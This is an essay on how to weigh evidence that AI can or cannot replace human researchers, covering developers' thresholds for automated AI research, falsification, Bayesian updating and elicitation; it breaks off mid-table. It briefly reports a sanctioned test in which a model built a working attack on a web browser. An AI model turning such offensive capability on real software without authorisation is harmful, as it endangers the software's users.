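# What counts as evidence that AI can or cannot replace human researchers

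## What the claim that AI cannot replace researchers means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use it to write code, help run experiments and look for errors, and people disagree about how far this can go. Some hold that AI cannot replace human researchers. Others answer with test scores, company reports or an example of a hard problem that an AI solved. Much of the disagreement arises because "AI cannot replace human researchers" can mean many things, so an observation may refute one meaning but not another.

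The dispute matters most for research on AI. Systems that could do that research might speed up their own improvement, leaving less time to prepare for any dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three leading AI developers, each include thresholds for automated AI research in their safety rules.

### Models, agents and researchers

In this debate, an AI model is nearly always a large language model, a program that its makers train on huge amounts of text, and later on tasks with graded answers, until it produces useful text and code on request. A model becomes an agent when software, called a scaffold or harness, lets it run commands, read the results and work step by step towards a goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes harnesses as "software setups that provide them with extra tools to complete tasks". The same model can do much more in a good scaffold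 than in a poor one, so a statement about what "AI" can do ought to name both the model and the scaffold. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests, risks and safety decisions. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview although it had decided not to make the model generally available.

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers what their daily work involves. They described a cycle of choosing a problem, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, writing and debugging the code, running the experiment, and interpreting the result. These steps take very different amounts of time. Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but by their own descriptions this part goes quickly. All eight found engineering and debugging time-consuming, and it remained central to their work even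 as they became more senior. One had spent at least a month writing variants of a single model component.

### Three ambiguous words

"Cannot" may refer to a particular model, to the methods companies now use to build models, or to every machine that anyone will ever build, and these meanings are easily confused. One of Owen's interviewees said the reasoning of GPT-4, then a well-known OpenAI model, seemed "a little bit too shallow" for designing efficient code for AI chips. That remark concerns one product, and a successor can make it obsolete within months. The same person thought next-token prediction, the basic training method of language models, "a far cry away" from the behaviour that research requires. This objection would hold for as long as companies rely on that method, but neither remark is about what machines could ever do. On that longer view, Owen notes that researchers' forecasts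 of when AI will be able to do all of an AI researcher's tasks range from years to centuries.

"Replace" is equally unclear. An AI can replace a person at a task, such as fixing a bug, or in a job, which combines many tasks with responsibility for their results. It can also replace a whole staff. Some people use the word more loosely, for a laboratory that keeps all its staff and gets as much extra progress from AI as it would from a second staff.

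The claim also depends on which researchers it refers to. An older version of Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher". OpenAI's threshold refers to a mid-career engineer, and according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), the company announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". A laboratory needs different things from an intern than from the scientist who decides what the intern should work on. Research differs between fields at least as much as between ranks. Anthropic's current policy names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could be dangerous, but the company tests only for AI research, in part because that field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths". Success in AI research may not carry over to a science in which each experiment requires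 a wet laboratory and weeks of waiting.

### Four claims

Most of what people mean by the sentence comes down to one of four claims.

The task claim is that no current AI system can complete a well-specified research task of several hours without help. It is the easiest of the four claims to test, and there is already evidence against it in security research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company's security experts gave the model Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way to break in. The experts supervised only for safety and validation and could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that the experts later found lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. For AI research, OpenAI now tests models on bugs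 from its own experiments that took its researchers hours to days to fix. A model that fixed one of these bugs unaided would provide comparable evidence against the claim.

The project claim is that no current AI system can plan, run and judge a whole research project to a publishable standard. A system would count against this claim if, given only a field and a budget of computing time, it chose a question, ran the experiments, decided which results to trust, and wrote a paper that expert reviewers accepted, all without human guidance. People tend to forget that judging is part of the project. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to try a method from a published paper and getting back a report that the method had failed. A system that cannot tell whether the method is bad or its own code is bad has not finished the project.

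The staff claim is that no current AI system could replace a laboratory's researchers without slowing its progress. A laboratory could refute it by moving all its researchers to other work for half a year, leaving the research to AI, and progressing as fast as before. The experiment would be expensive, so a company probably wouldn't try it unless it already half expected it to succeed. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". That statement describes what laboratories are doing, whereas the staff claim is about what would happen if they tried to replace their researchers with AI.

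The permanent claim is that no AI system will ever be able to replace human researchers. A single system that did so would refute the claim.

The claims are roughly nested. A system that fails at every task of several hours will not complete a project made up of such tasks, and systems that cannot complete projects will not keep a laboratory running. So if the task claim is true, the project and staff claims are very probably true as well. The reverse does not hold. For example, the browser attack counts against the task claim but leaves the staff claim about as likely as before. The permanent claim implies the staff claim, because if no system will ever do something, no system does it now. Many bad arguments on this subject defend one of the four claims and then conclude another. Three of the claims also contain the word "current", so they need a date, because they may stop being true within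 months.

### Where the companies draw the line

The developers settled some of these ambiguities in different ways when they wrote their safety rules. They had to settle them because crossing a threshold obliges them to take precautions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives the most explicit definition. Anthropic will treat its threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to advance at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For this second case, it must also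 be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Doubling the rate of AI progress is a harder condition to meet than it may sound, because progress compounds. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power behind a model triples and the efficiency of the algorithms also triples, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year. Anthropic also warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress. If experiments already have to wait for chips, for example, thinking of them twice as fast mostly makes the wait longer. Readers had found that the policy's February 2026 version could be read either way, and Anthropic (2026) recorded the correction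 in the policy's version history that April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level, which requires stricter security, when its impact equals giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A critical essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI uses a factor of five where Anthropic uses two, and that nobody can measure a "generational improvement" because OpenAI has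 not defined it. The objection about measurement is fair, but the comparison of factors is weaker, because Anthropic counts overall capabilities against the fastest sustained pace it has seen, while OpenAI counts calendar time against 2024. These definitions may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

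Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to lead to severe harm by some foreseeable path. The levels for machine-learning research, one for automation and one for acceleration, mark the point at which a model's abilities could, if poorly managed, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". FutureSearch reports that Google lists both levels as not reached for its model Gemini 4 Argon.

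For most dangerous abilities, Google's tests have to err on the side of caution because outsiders may work harder than the company's own testers to draw those abilities out of a model. However, Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use its own record of speeding up that research, alongside tests, to judge how close a model is. The assumption is reasonable for a company of that size, but it makes Google's account of its own progress part of the measurement.

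None of these thresholds matches the staff claim, which matters to anyone citing them. If models could do everything Anthropic's researchers do, but at ten times the cost, the staff claim would be false and the substitution case would still be unmet. If AI capabilities advanced twice as fast while every researcher stayed and remained indispensable, Anthropic's threshold would be met and the staff claim would still hold. OpenAI's High level is even further from the staff claim because it describes an assistant, which works with a person. A system might reach that level without finishing a long task alone, if many small pieces of help added up to the same impact.

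### Replacing, assisting and accelerating

An AI assists researchers when they do the work with its help. It accelerates research when the same researchers get more results, or get them sooner. It replaces researchers when the results would keep coming without them.

Acceleration and replacement are easy to confuse because both raise output per person. Suppose a researcher who used to run two experiments a week now runs twenty with a team of agents. Output has risen tenfold, but it may fall to nothing if the researcher leaves, because no one is left to pick the experiments or notice when a result is too good to be true. The size of the gain does not show whether the work still depends on the researcher. A laboratory could also replace people without any acceleration, if machines did the same work at the same pace.

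The stages may well follow one another. Kumari reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects systems that now help researchers with code and experiments to increasingly "drive their own development". That is a forecast, and measuring how much AI helps today does not confirm it.

### When AI does 95% of the hours

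Suppose a research project takes 1,000 hours of work. A person spends 50 of them choosing the question, and an AI does the other 950. Has the AI replaced the researcher?

Suppose a project takes a researcher 1,000 hours, and AI can do all but 50 hours of the work. If the AI works ten times as fast as a person, its share takes 95 hours and the project takes 145, about a seventh of the old time. The person's 50 hours remain however fast the AI becomes, so the project can never go more than twenty times as fast. (This assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the experiments take no time to run.) A laboratory with a hundred such researchers could keep its old pace with five of them, or it could keep all hundred and attempt twenty times as many projects, if it had enough chips. The AI's abilities are the same in both cases, so whether ninety-five people lose their jobs depends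 on which option the managers choose.

Owen's interviews suggest that hours are also a poor measure of what matters. He showed participants a sample task, which was to replace one component of a model with a more efficient variant and test the result. One said that an AI able to do such tasks would automate 60% of their time, while another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Most participants also called planning vital, though it took little of their time.

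In this case the task claim is false, provided that the person steps back once the question is fixed. If the 50 hours consist of small corrections throughout the project, even the task claim might be true. The staff claim is still true in its strict form, because a laboratory with no staff would have no one to choose its questions, although it could manage with far fewer people. The case does not affect the permanent claim.

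Strictly speaking, the project claim still stands, because choosing the question is part of planning a project. But the case as described does not show whether the person was needed or merely present. To find out, a laboratory could let the AI choose the questions for half of its projects and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which projects those were. If the projects with human questions were clearly better, the person's 5% included work that the AI could not do. If the reviewers saw no difference, that would seriously weaken the project claim too.

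## When an observation supports or refutes a claim of inability

Each of the four claims is that no AI system can do a certain thing. Logicians call such a statement a universal negative. One genuine instance refutes it, but it can't be proved by failures, however many there are. The law of conservation of energy has the same form, since a single working perpetual motion machine would overturn it no matter how many earlier attempts had failed.

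### One instance against many failures

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of scientific method on this asymmetry. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he called a theory scientific if it rules out some conceivable observations, which he named its potential falsifiers. A theory that survives its tests has "proved its mettle", but only for the time being, because a later test may overthrow it. By this standard, the claim that AI will never replace researchers is scientific, since one system could refute it. The prediction that AI will replace them some day can't be tested until it is given a deadline, because every failure is compatible with a later success.

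The task, project and staff claims cover only the limited number of current systems, but trying each system would not prove inability. The claims are about what a system can do, so they cover every combination of prompts, tools and time that people could run it with, and there are too many combinations to try.

Many sceptics mean something weaker than "never". "AI cannot reliably finish a research project" is a claim about how often AI succeeds. One finished project does not refute it, because a system that succeeds once in fifty attempts is still unreliable. A single success does refute the claim that AI can never finish a project, but it is very little evidence that AI usually can, and replacing a researcher presumably requires something closer to usual success.

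Popper wrote that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", and he counted a theory as falsified only once someone had found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. An AI run may be hard to repeat, because a model gives different answers each time and its developer may withdraw it. But what the run produced often lasts, and anyone with the right software can check a proof or try an attack on a browser again. This shows that the result is good, but not how much of the work the AI did. To establish that, people need either the full record of the run or a second run.

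### Whether the instance is genuine

People who reject a counterexample usually accept the logic but deny that the example is really a case of the thing in question. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why this reply is always available. He argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. The physicist derives a prediction from the hypothesis together with other theories, including theories about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these is wrong, but not which.

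Duhem's best-known example is a test of Newton's theory of light. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's measurements showed that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem denied that this refuted the claim that light consists of projectiles, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, and physicists could have changed those instead. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each piece.

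The same reasoning applies to Astra's attack on a web browser, described earlier. The attack refutes the task claim only if it really worked, finding it counts as research, the experts who supervised the run gave no useful hints, and nobody had already published the weakness where the model could have learned it in training. Anyone who denies one of these conditions can keep the task claim.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he held that people can keep any statement "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs, if necessary by "pleading hallucination". He was not recommending this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that he thought people normally choose the revision that disturbs the rest of their beliefs least. Duhem probably would not have gone even as far as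 Quine. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem's view does not imply that adjustments elsewhere could always save a hypothesis. So being able to question an instance is no reason to think it is bad unless the doubt is a good one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to rescue Newton's theory from conflicting observations, which help to tell good doubts from bad ones. When Uranus strayed from the orbit the theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Adams and Leverrier calculated where that planet should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and astronomers later supposed that a planet called Vulcan lay between it and the sun. That attempt failed, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.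 Both attempts were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, because they could test each one by looking for the planet.

This fits Popper's rule that such additions are acceptable only if they make the theory easier to test. "The model had seen the answer in training" can satisfy the rule, because it would lead us to expect that the answer can be found in material that existed before the training ended, and that the model will do worse on comparable problems written later. If neither is true, the objection has failed, as the hypothesis of the planet Vulcan did. "It only imitated research" satisfies the rule only if the objector names something that an imitator would get wrong.

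Some critics doubt a result because they distrust the people who report it. Popper allowed that such doubts can be right, and gave alleged occult phenomena as an example. But if others can repeat an experiment, he wanted critics either to accept it or to answer it with an experiment of their own. A sceptic who doubts a result from a public model can therefore be expected to repeat the experiment. If only the developer can run the model, the developer is responsible for publishing enough for others to check the result.

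### How far one observation should move an opinion

Few instances are either certainly genuine or certainly spurious, so it helps to have a way of reasoning in degrees. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then takes a simple form:

*odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

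Odds here are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose someone gives the task claim a 75% chance of being true, which is odds of 3 to 1. A tester now gives one AI system one research task. If the claim is true, the system should fail, but hidden help or careless grading might make a failure look like a success. Say that this happens 2% of the time. If the claim is false, some current system can do such a task, but perhaps not this system or not this task. Say that the chance of success is then 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

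If the system fails, the likelihood ratio is 98% divided by 60%, or about 1.6. The odds of the claim rise from 3:1 to about 4.9:1, and its probability rises from 75% to 83%. If the system succeeds, the ratio is 2% divided by 40%, or one twentieth. The odds fall to 3:20, and the probability to 13%. A success therefore changes the person's belief much more than a failure does. This is the asymmetry Popper described, except that a success makes the claim less probable without conclusively refuting it.

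Duhem's problem affects the 2% estimate for spurious successes. Someone who puts that rate at 20% gets a likelihood ratio of one half, and still gives the claim a 60% chance after seeing the same success. The two people can reasonably disagree about how often such a test produces a spurious success, and they can investigate by reading the records of the run and grading the work again.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

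The failure in this example was weak evidence because a failure was quite likely even if the claim were false. Suppose the tester had used the best available system on a task that it would fail only 5% of the time if the claim were false. The ratio would then be 98 to 5, and one failure would raise the probability from 75% to 98%. So a failure is strong evidence for a claim of inability when the system would probably have succeeded if the claim were false.

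People often deny this by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan's earliest known use to an 1895 dispute about foreign boulders in England. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates brought some of them as anchors. If a glacier had brought them, he asked, where was the heap of debris it should have left at its front? Thomas Sheppard replied that there might well be such a heap, and that its absence would not rule out an ice sheet anyway. He quoted the slogan, attributing it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence, reasoning that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces in innumerable places, and there were hardly any. Bell was consistent if the slogan applies only where traces are unlikely to survive or be found.

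The philosopher Elliott Sober later put this in terms of probability, as Brewer recounts. Strictly speaking, the slogan is false, because failing to find evidence counts at least slightly against a hypothesis that made finding it more likely. When the evidence was unlikely to be found anyway, this effect is so small that ignoring it does little harm. The coelacanth, for example, is a fish missing from the later fossil record, and it was thought to have been extinct since the Cretaceous until someone caught a live one in 1938.

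Whether the absence of a success counts against AI therefore depends on who has looked and what they would have reported. If a public model could fix a common kind of programming error, some of its many users would have noticed within days, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that it can't. No laboratory is known to have handed all its research to AI, but this is only weak evidence for the staff claim. A laboratory might not try this even if it would work, because it could make more progress by keeping both its people and its AI, and one that did try might keep the result secret. Similarly, the fact that nobody has found a limit to AI is good evidence that it has none only if someone would have found one by now.

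Brewer objects that the probabilistic view leaves out how an absence can guide research. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's plates began to move. Some argue for a later start because certain rocks are missing from the older record, although such old rocks might not have survived. Brewer thinks they are right to treat this absence as evidence, because it leads them to investigate whether erosion or a hotter Earth could have destroyed the rocks. That makes the absence worth investigating, but it doesn't make a later start more probable. Similarly, a missing AI success can be worth explaining even when it should hardly change anyone's opinion of what AI can do.

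### Severe tests

A likelihood ratio can mislead because it depends on which two hypotheses are compared. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives the example of seeing one white swan. This observation is impossible if all swans are black and quite likely if 90% are white, so it overwhelmingly favours the second hypothesis, but it hardly tests whether the figure is 90% rather than 30% or 60%. Similarly, one AI success strongly favours "AI can do 90% of research tasks" over "AI can do none", but gives almost no reason to believe the 90% figure.

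Mayo's remedy is to ask how severe the test was. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false.

To judge a published success or failure, readers need to know how many attempts it was selected from. Suppose a company lets a system attempt 50 research projects and publishes the best one as proof that the system is a competent researcher. Even if the system succeeds at only 1 project in 50 on average, the company has about a 64% chance of at least one success to publish. That success may refute the claim that the system can never complete such a project, but the claim that it is a competent researcher has not passed a severe test. Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who asks a model 200 questions and posts the silliest answer has about an 87% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, even if the model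 is right on 99% of such questions.

Statisticians disagree about whether a result supports a hypothesis less if somebody made up the hypothesis to fit it instead of stating it beforehand. On the view that Mayo opposes, this makes no difference, because once the data are in, only the likelihoods of the competing hypotheses matter. Mayo replies that anyone can make up a hypothesis that fits perfectly. For example, after a model fails a puzzle, somebody could propose that "AI lacks exactly the ability that this puzzle requires". That hypothesis makes the failure certain, and somebody could make up a similar one for any other puzzle.

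Defenders of likelihoods can answer that a made-up hypothesis was improbable to begin with. They can also treat the selection as part of the observation, since "the company found one success among 50 projects and published it" is a different observation from "the system succeeded on the one project it attempted". These answers don't settle the dispute in statistics, but they remove much of the practical difference between the two sides when judging reports about AI, because the reader has to find out how the result came to be reported in either case.

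### No successes in n attempts

Sometimes the record consists only of failures, and there is a simple formula for how much they show. If a system's true success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no successes, the 95% upper limit on the system's success rate is about 78% after two failures, 26% after ten, 10% after thirty, and 1% after about 300. If the true rate were at the limit or higher, a run with no successes would happen at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. In Mayo's terms, ten failures are a fairly severe test of the claim that the system succeeds less than 26% of the time, but a poor test of the claim that it succeeds less than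 5% of the time.

The formula gives a valid limit on the success rate only if the attempts are independent and representative. Ten runs on one problem with the same faulty prompt should count as closer to one attempt than to ten. Even ten properly set up runs limit the success rate only on that problem, and provide little evidence about research in general. The attempts also have to use the systems and working conditions that the claim covers. A poor setup can make a capable system fail every time, and the formula does not correct for this.

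A low success rate can also be enough to make a system useful. Thirty straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of 9%. At that rate, a system would succeed at least once in twenty attempts about 85% of the time. That is very useful if checking the answers is quick, but much less so if a scientist needs a week to check each one.

The same arithmetic applies to successes. If a system succeeds in ten out of ten attempts, we can conclude, at the same level of confidence, that its failure rate is below 26%. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate of 75%.

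### Refining a claim and moving the goalposts

When a system does what someone said it could not do, that person often adds a condition. This is fair if the condition was part of the claim all along, but sometimes the person is changing the claim after seeing the result. A workable test is whether they stated or clearly implied the condition beforehand.

It is easy to judge whether an observation refutes a claim of inability when the claim's conditions are written down. The task claim includes the words "without help", so a sceptic who finds that a person supplied the key idea has a fair objection. It also includes "well-specified", so it already allows for people specifying the task. In the browser case, it was fair to object that the first attack worked only on a build without some of the usual protections, since breaking into a widely used browser clearly implies breaking into the version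 that people use. Astra then broke into that version too. Saying afterwards that only AI research counts would add a condition, because the task claim does not name a field.

People can disagree about which conditions a claim of inability clearly implies. One test is whether the condition would be fair to a human researcher. A rule against copying the answer can go unstated, because everyone would object to a student having the answer sheet during an exam. But a rule against using published methods would disqualify nearly every scientist, so a sceptic who wants to apply it to AI has to say so in advance.

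A condition that fails the test may still belong to a true claim. Popper allowed scientists to change their definitions if they treated the changed theory as a new one and tested it again. He ruled out quiet changes in how people use a word. A sceptic can therefore revise a claim honestly by saying, "I was wrong that AI cannot finish such a task, and I now think it cannot choose which tasks are worth doing." The new claim needs its own evidence, though, and the sceptic should count the old one as a wrong prediction.

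People who believe in AI's abilities can also change a claim after seeing the results, by lowering the standard for success. Someone might predict that AI will carry out a research project alone, then offer as proof a paper for which people chose the question and threw away the bad drafts. That paper does not fulfill the prediction, because the AI did not work alone. It is the same mistake to decide, after a long run of failures, that "can" only meant one success in a hundred attempts. The next model may well succeed where a current one fails, but that does not defend a claim about current models.

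Companies can avoid the suspicion by dating their changes, as Anthropic did when it corrected its research threshold, so that anyone can compare the date with later results. OpenAI was rewriting its framework shortly before it announced its automated research intern, so anyone who judges that system against OpenAI's thresholds should say which version they are using.

The test applies to what a particular person said. If one sceptic said that AI would never write a working program and another always said that it would never choose a good research question, the first was wrong and the second has not changed their claim. When people whose claims have failed drop out of the debate and the others repeat their original claims, "the sceptics" can seem to be retreating even though none of those who remain has changed position.

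## What a failed attempt shows

Most of the evidence that AI cannot do research consists of occasions when an AI tried some piece of research and failed. Getting from the failure to the inability takes more premises than people usually state:

1. The system failed at the task.
2. The conditions were fair.
3. A capable system would have succeeded under those conditions.
4. Therefore, the system lacks the capability.

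The logic is fine, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. In practice, any of the three can be false.

A report that the system failed may itself be wrong, because a grader can mark a good answer as bad, or the task may have no solution. Anthropic had an AI compare its test results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and this turned up grading failures, problems with the format of submissions, and other faults that could have changed scores. Anthropic thinks the overall picture is still right, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. Reporting the highest score protects against a grader that occasionally rejects a good answer, but not against one that rejects every good answer.

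### The same model in a different set-up

Whether the conditions were fair depends mostly on elicitation, the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools, time and further training. Pasting a question into a chatbot once involves almost no elicitation. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's testers studied the failures and rewrote prompts to address them, varied how much text they gave the model, and tried giving it an external memory.

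A model that fails a question can sometimes answer it when it is reworded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about twenty models on the same questions in several wordings. Of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, that the median model failed in the original wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording and 28% in most other wordings. Of the problems solved in the original wording, 18% were failed in at least one other. Rewording helped much less on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. The median model answered 2.9% of those questions correctly in the original wording and 6.5% in at least one wording, so a failure there usually meant that the model lacked the answer.

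The scaffold can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports running Astra in two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. Those two runs also used different settings for how long the model reasons, but at the same maximum setting the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%. The better result also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000.

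The two scaffolds differed in memory. In the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should cope with those conditions. The standard scaffold is therefore good for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in it, so the fair measure of progress is the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the standard score badly understated what Astra could do. At the same reasoning setting, the better memory removed about 96% of the shortfall.

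Opus 4.6 provides a second case, closer to AI research. It was asked to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. The model's best result was 190-fold in the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold in an experimental one. Anthropic took this gap as a sign that its tools, rather than the model, were setting the limit. A later Anthropic system card lists a standard-scaffold result of 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5, so a comparison using only that scaffold would have made the newer model look weaker.

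Crediting the scaffold in such cases makes little difference to the claims at issue here, unless the scaffold contains part of the solution. The claims are about AI systems, and a laboratory that wanted to replace researchers would use the best scaffold it could find. TNW points out that Astra's 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. Keeping a model's own reasoning, however, gives it no information about the games. According to TNW, the chipmaker Nvidia built a scaffold that took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. To judge that result, one would need to know whether the scaffold's designers wrote in anything they knew about the games.

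### Performance and competence

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone discussed fair conditions for comparing humans and machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). The paper distinguishes performance, which is what a system does on some occasion, from the underlying knowledge or ability, called competence, which an awkward task can hide. Linguists have long used this distinction to explain why people who know their language well still garble sentences when tired.

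In one of Firestone's cases, an image classifier may label a patch of coloured static as a particular animal or object. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can call the patch static. When experimenters made people choose from the same list, they tended to pick the classifier's label, so some of the apparent difference in competence came from the difference in the task. Firestone therefore recommends putting machines under human limits or people under machine limits before comparing them, or else adapting the task to each.

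By that standard, the scaffold with more memory gives the fairer comparison on ARC-AGI-3, because the people who played the games remembered what they had tried. The match is imperfect, and in a third scaffold Astra could also write and run code, which the human players could not. People solve all of the games, so solutions exist, but a capable model may still be unable to find them with the standard scaffold.

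The distinction can be used to excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always say that the competence is there and something got in the way. Popper's rule for rescuing a theory also applies here. The defender should name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed once it is removed. A defender who cannot name an obstacle has only restated a belief in the model. In Astra's case, the obstacle was memory, and the prediction came true.

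### What a model would do if it tried

The third premise, that a capable system would have succeeded, depends on what "capable" means. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define a capability, roughly, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it tried (*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, 2024).

The word "reliably" is needed because people sometimes fail at things they can do. J. L. Austin, writing in the 1950s, described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He tried and conditions were fine, but one miss doesn't show that he can't putt. The third premise is therefore too strong as it stands. A capable system would probably have succeeded, and the probability depends on the task.

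The phrase "if it tried" covers cases where a model fails without attempting the task. A language model continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions, or with the sort of mediocre answer that often follows such a question on the internet. Such a failure is very little evidence about the model's ability.

However, it is hard to say what counts as trying for a machine, and in particular whether further training does. If it does, the definition is too generous, because enough training can create a new ability. Someone who would speak Finnish after a two-year course does not speak Finnish now. If training doesn't count, the definition is too strict, because a model trained to refuse a task would count as unable to do it, even if an hour of retraining brought the ability back. A sensible rule is to ask how much training was needed. If a few examples were enough, the model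 probably had the ability already. Whether it did matters less for replacing researchers than it does in philosophy, because a laboratory would happily pay for some extra training.

### The puzzles of 2025

Each premise of an argument from failure can be false on its own, as a well-known example shows. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out long chains of working before they answer. They tested the models on puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. A stack of *n* discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Near the point of collapse they also began to write less working, although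 they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Many readers took these results as proof that such models cannot reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that some of the failures were not failures of reasoning. Solving the puzzle with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models wrote a correct one. A different puzzle involved ferrying pairs of people across a river. Its larger versions had no solution, but the graders still marked the models as failing them. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was right.

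Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated both tests. When they left out the impossible versions, a model solved river puzzles with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi it still broke down at about eight discs, or 255 moves, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time. So the original river result was wrong, but part of the Hanoi result held up. The model had trouble carrying out a long procedure without mistakes and without tools, as most people do.

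These results are now out of date. ARC Prize observed that Astra, when it has a place to run code, writes its own search programs and planners for games it has never seen. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. Failures on newer tests have become outdated just as quickly. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3, which appeared only in March 2026. Those scores were informative about the models of that spring, but by September they no longer indicated what the best available model could do.

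### Why repeating a poor test adds little

We can calculate how much a run of failures should count. Let *e* be the probability that the elicitation was adequate, and *s* the probability that a capable system succeeds on any one attempt if it was. For simplicity, assume that a system always fails if it is incapable or the elicitation was inadequate.

A capable system can then fail *n* times in a row in two ways. Either the elicitation was inadequate, which has probability 1 − *e*, or it was adequate and the system was unlucky every time, which has probability *e*(1 − *s*)^*n*. An incapable system fails *n* times with certainty. The likelihood ratio in favour of inability is therefore:

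*likelihood ratio* = 1 / [(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *s*)^*n*]

With *s* at 0.8, the formula gives these values:

| Failures in a row | Ratio if *e* = 0.5 | Ratio if *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
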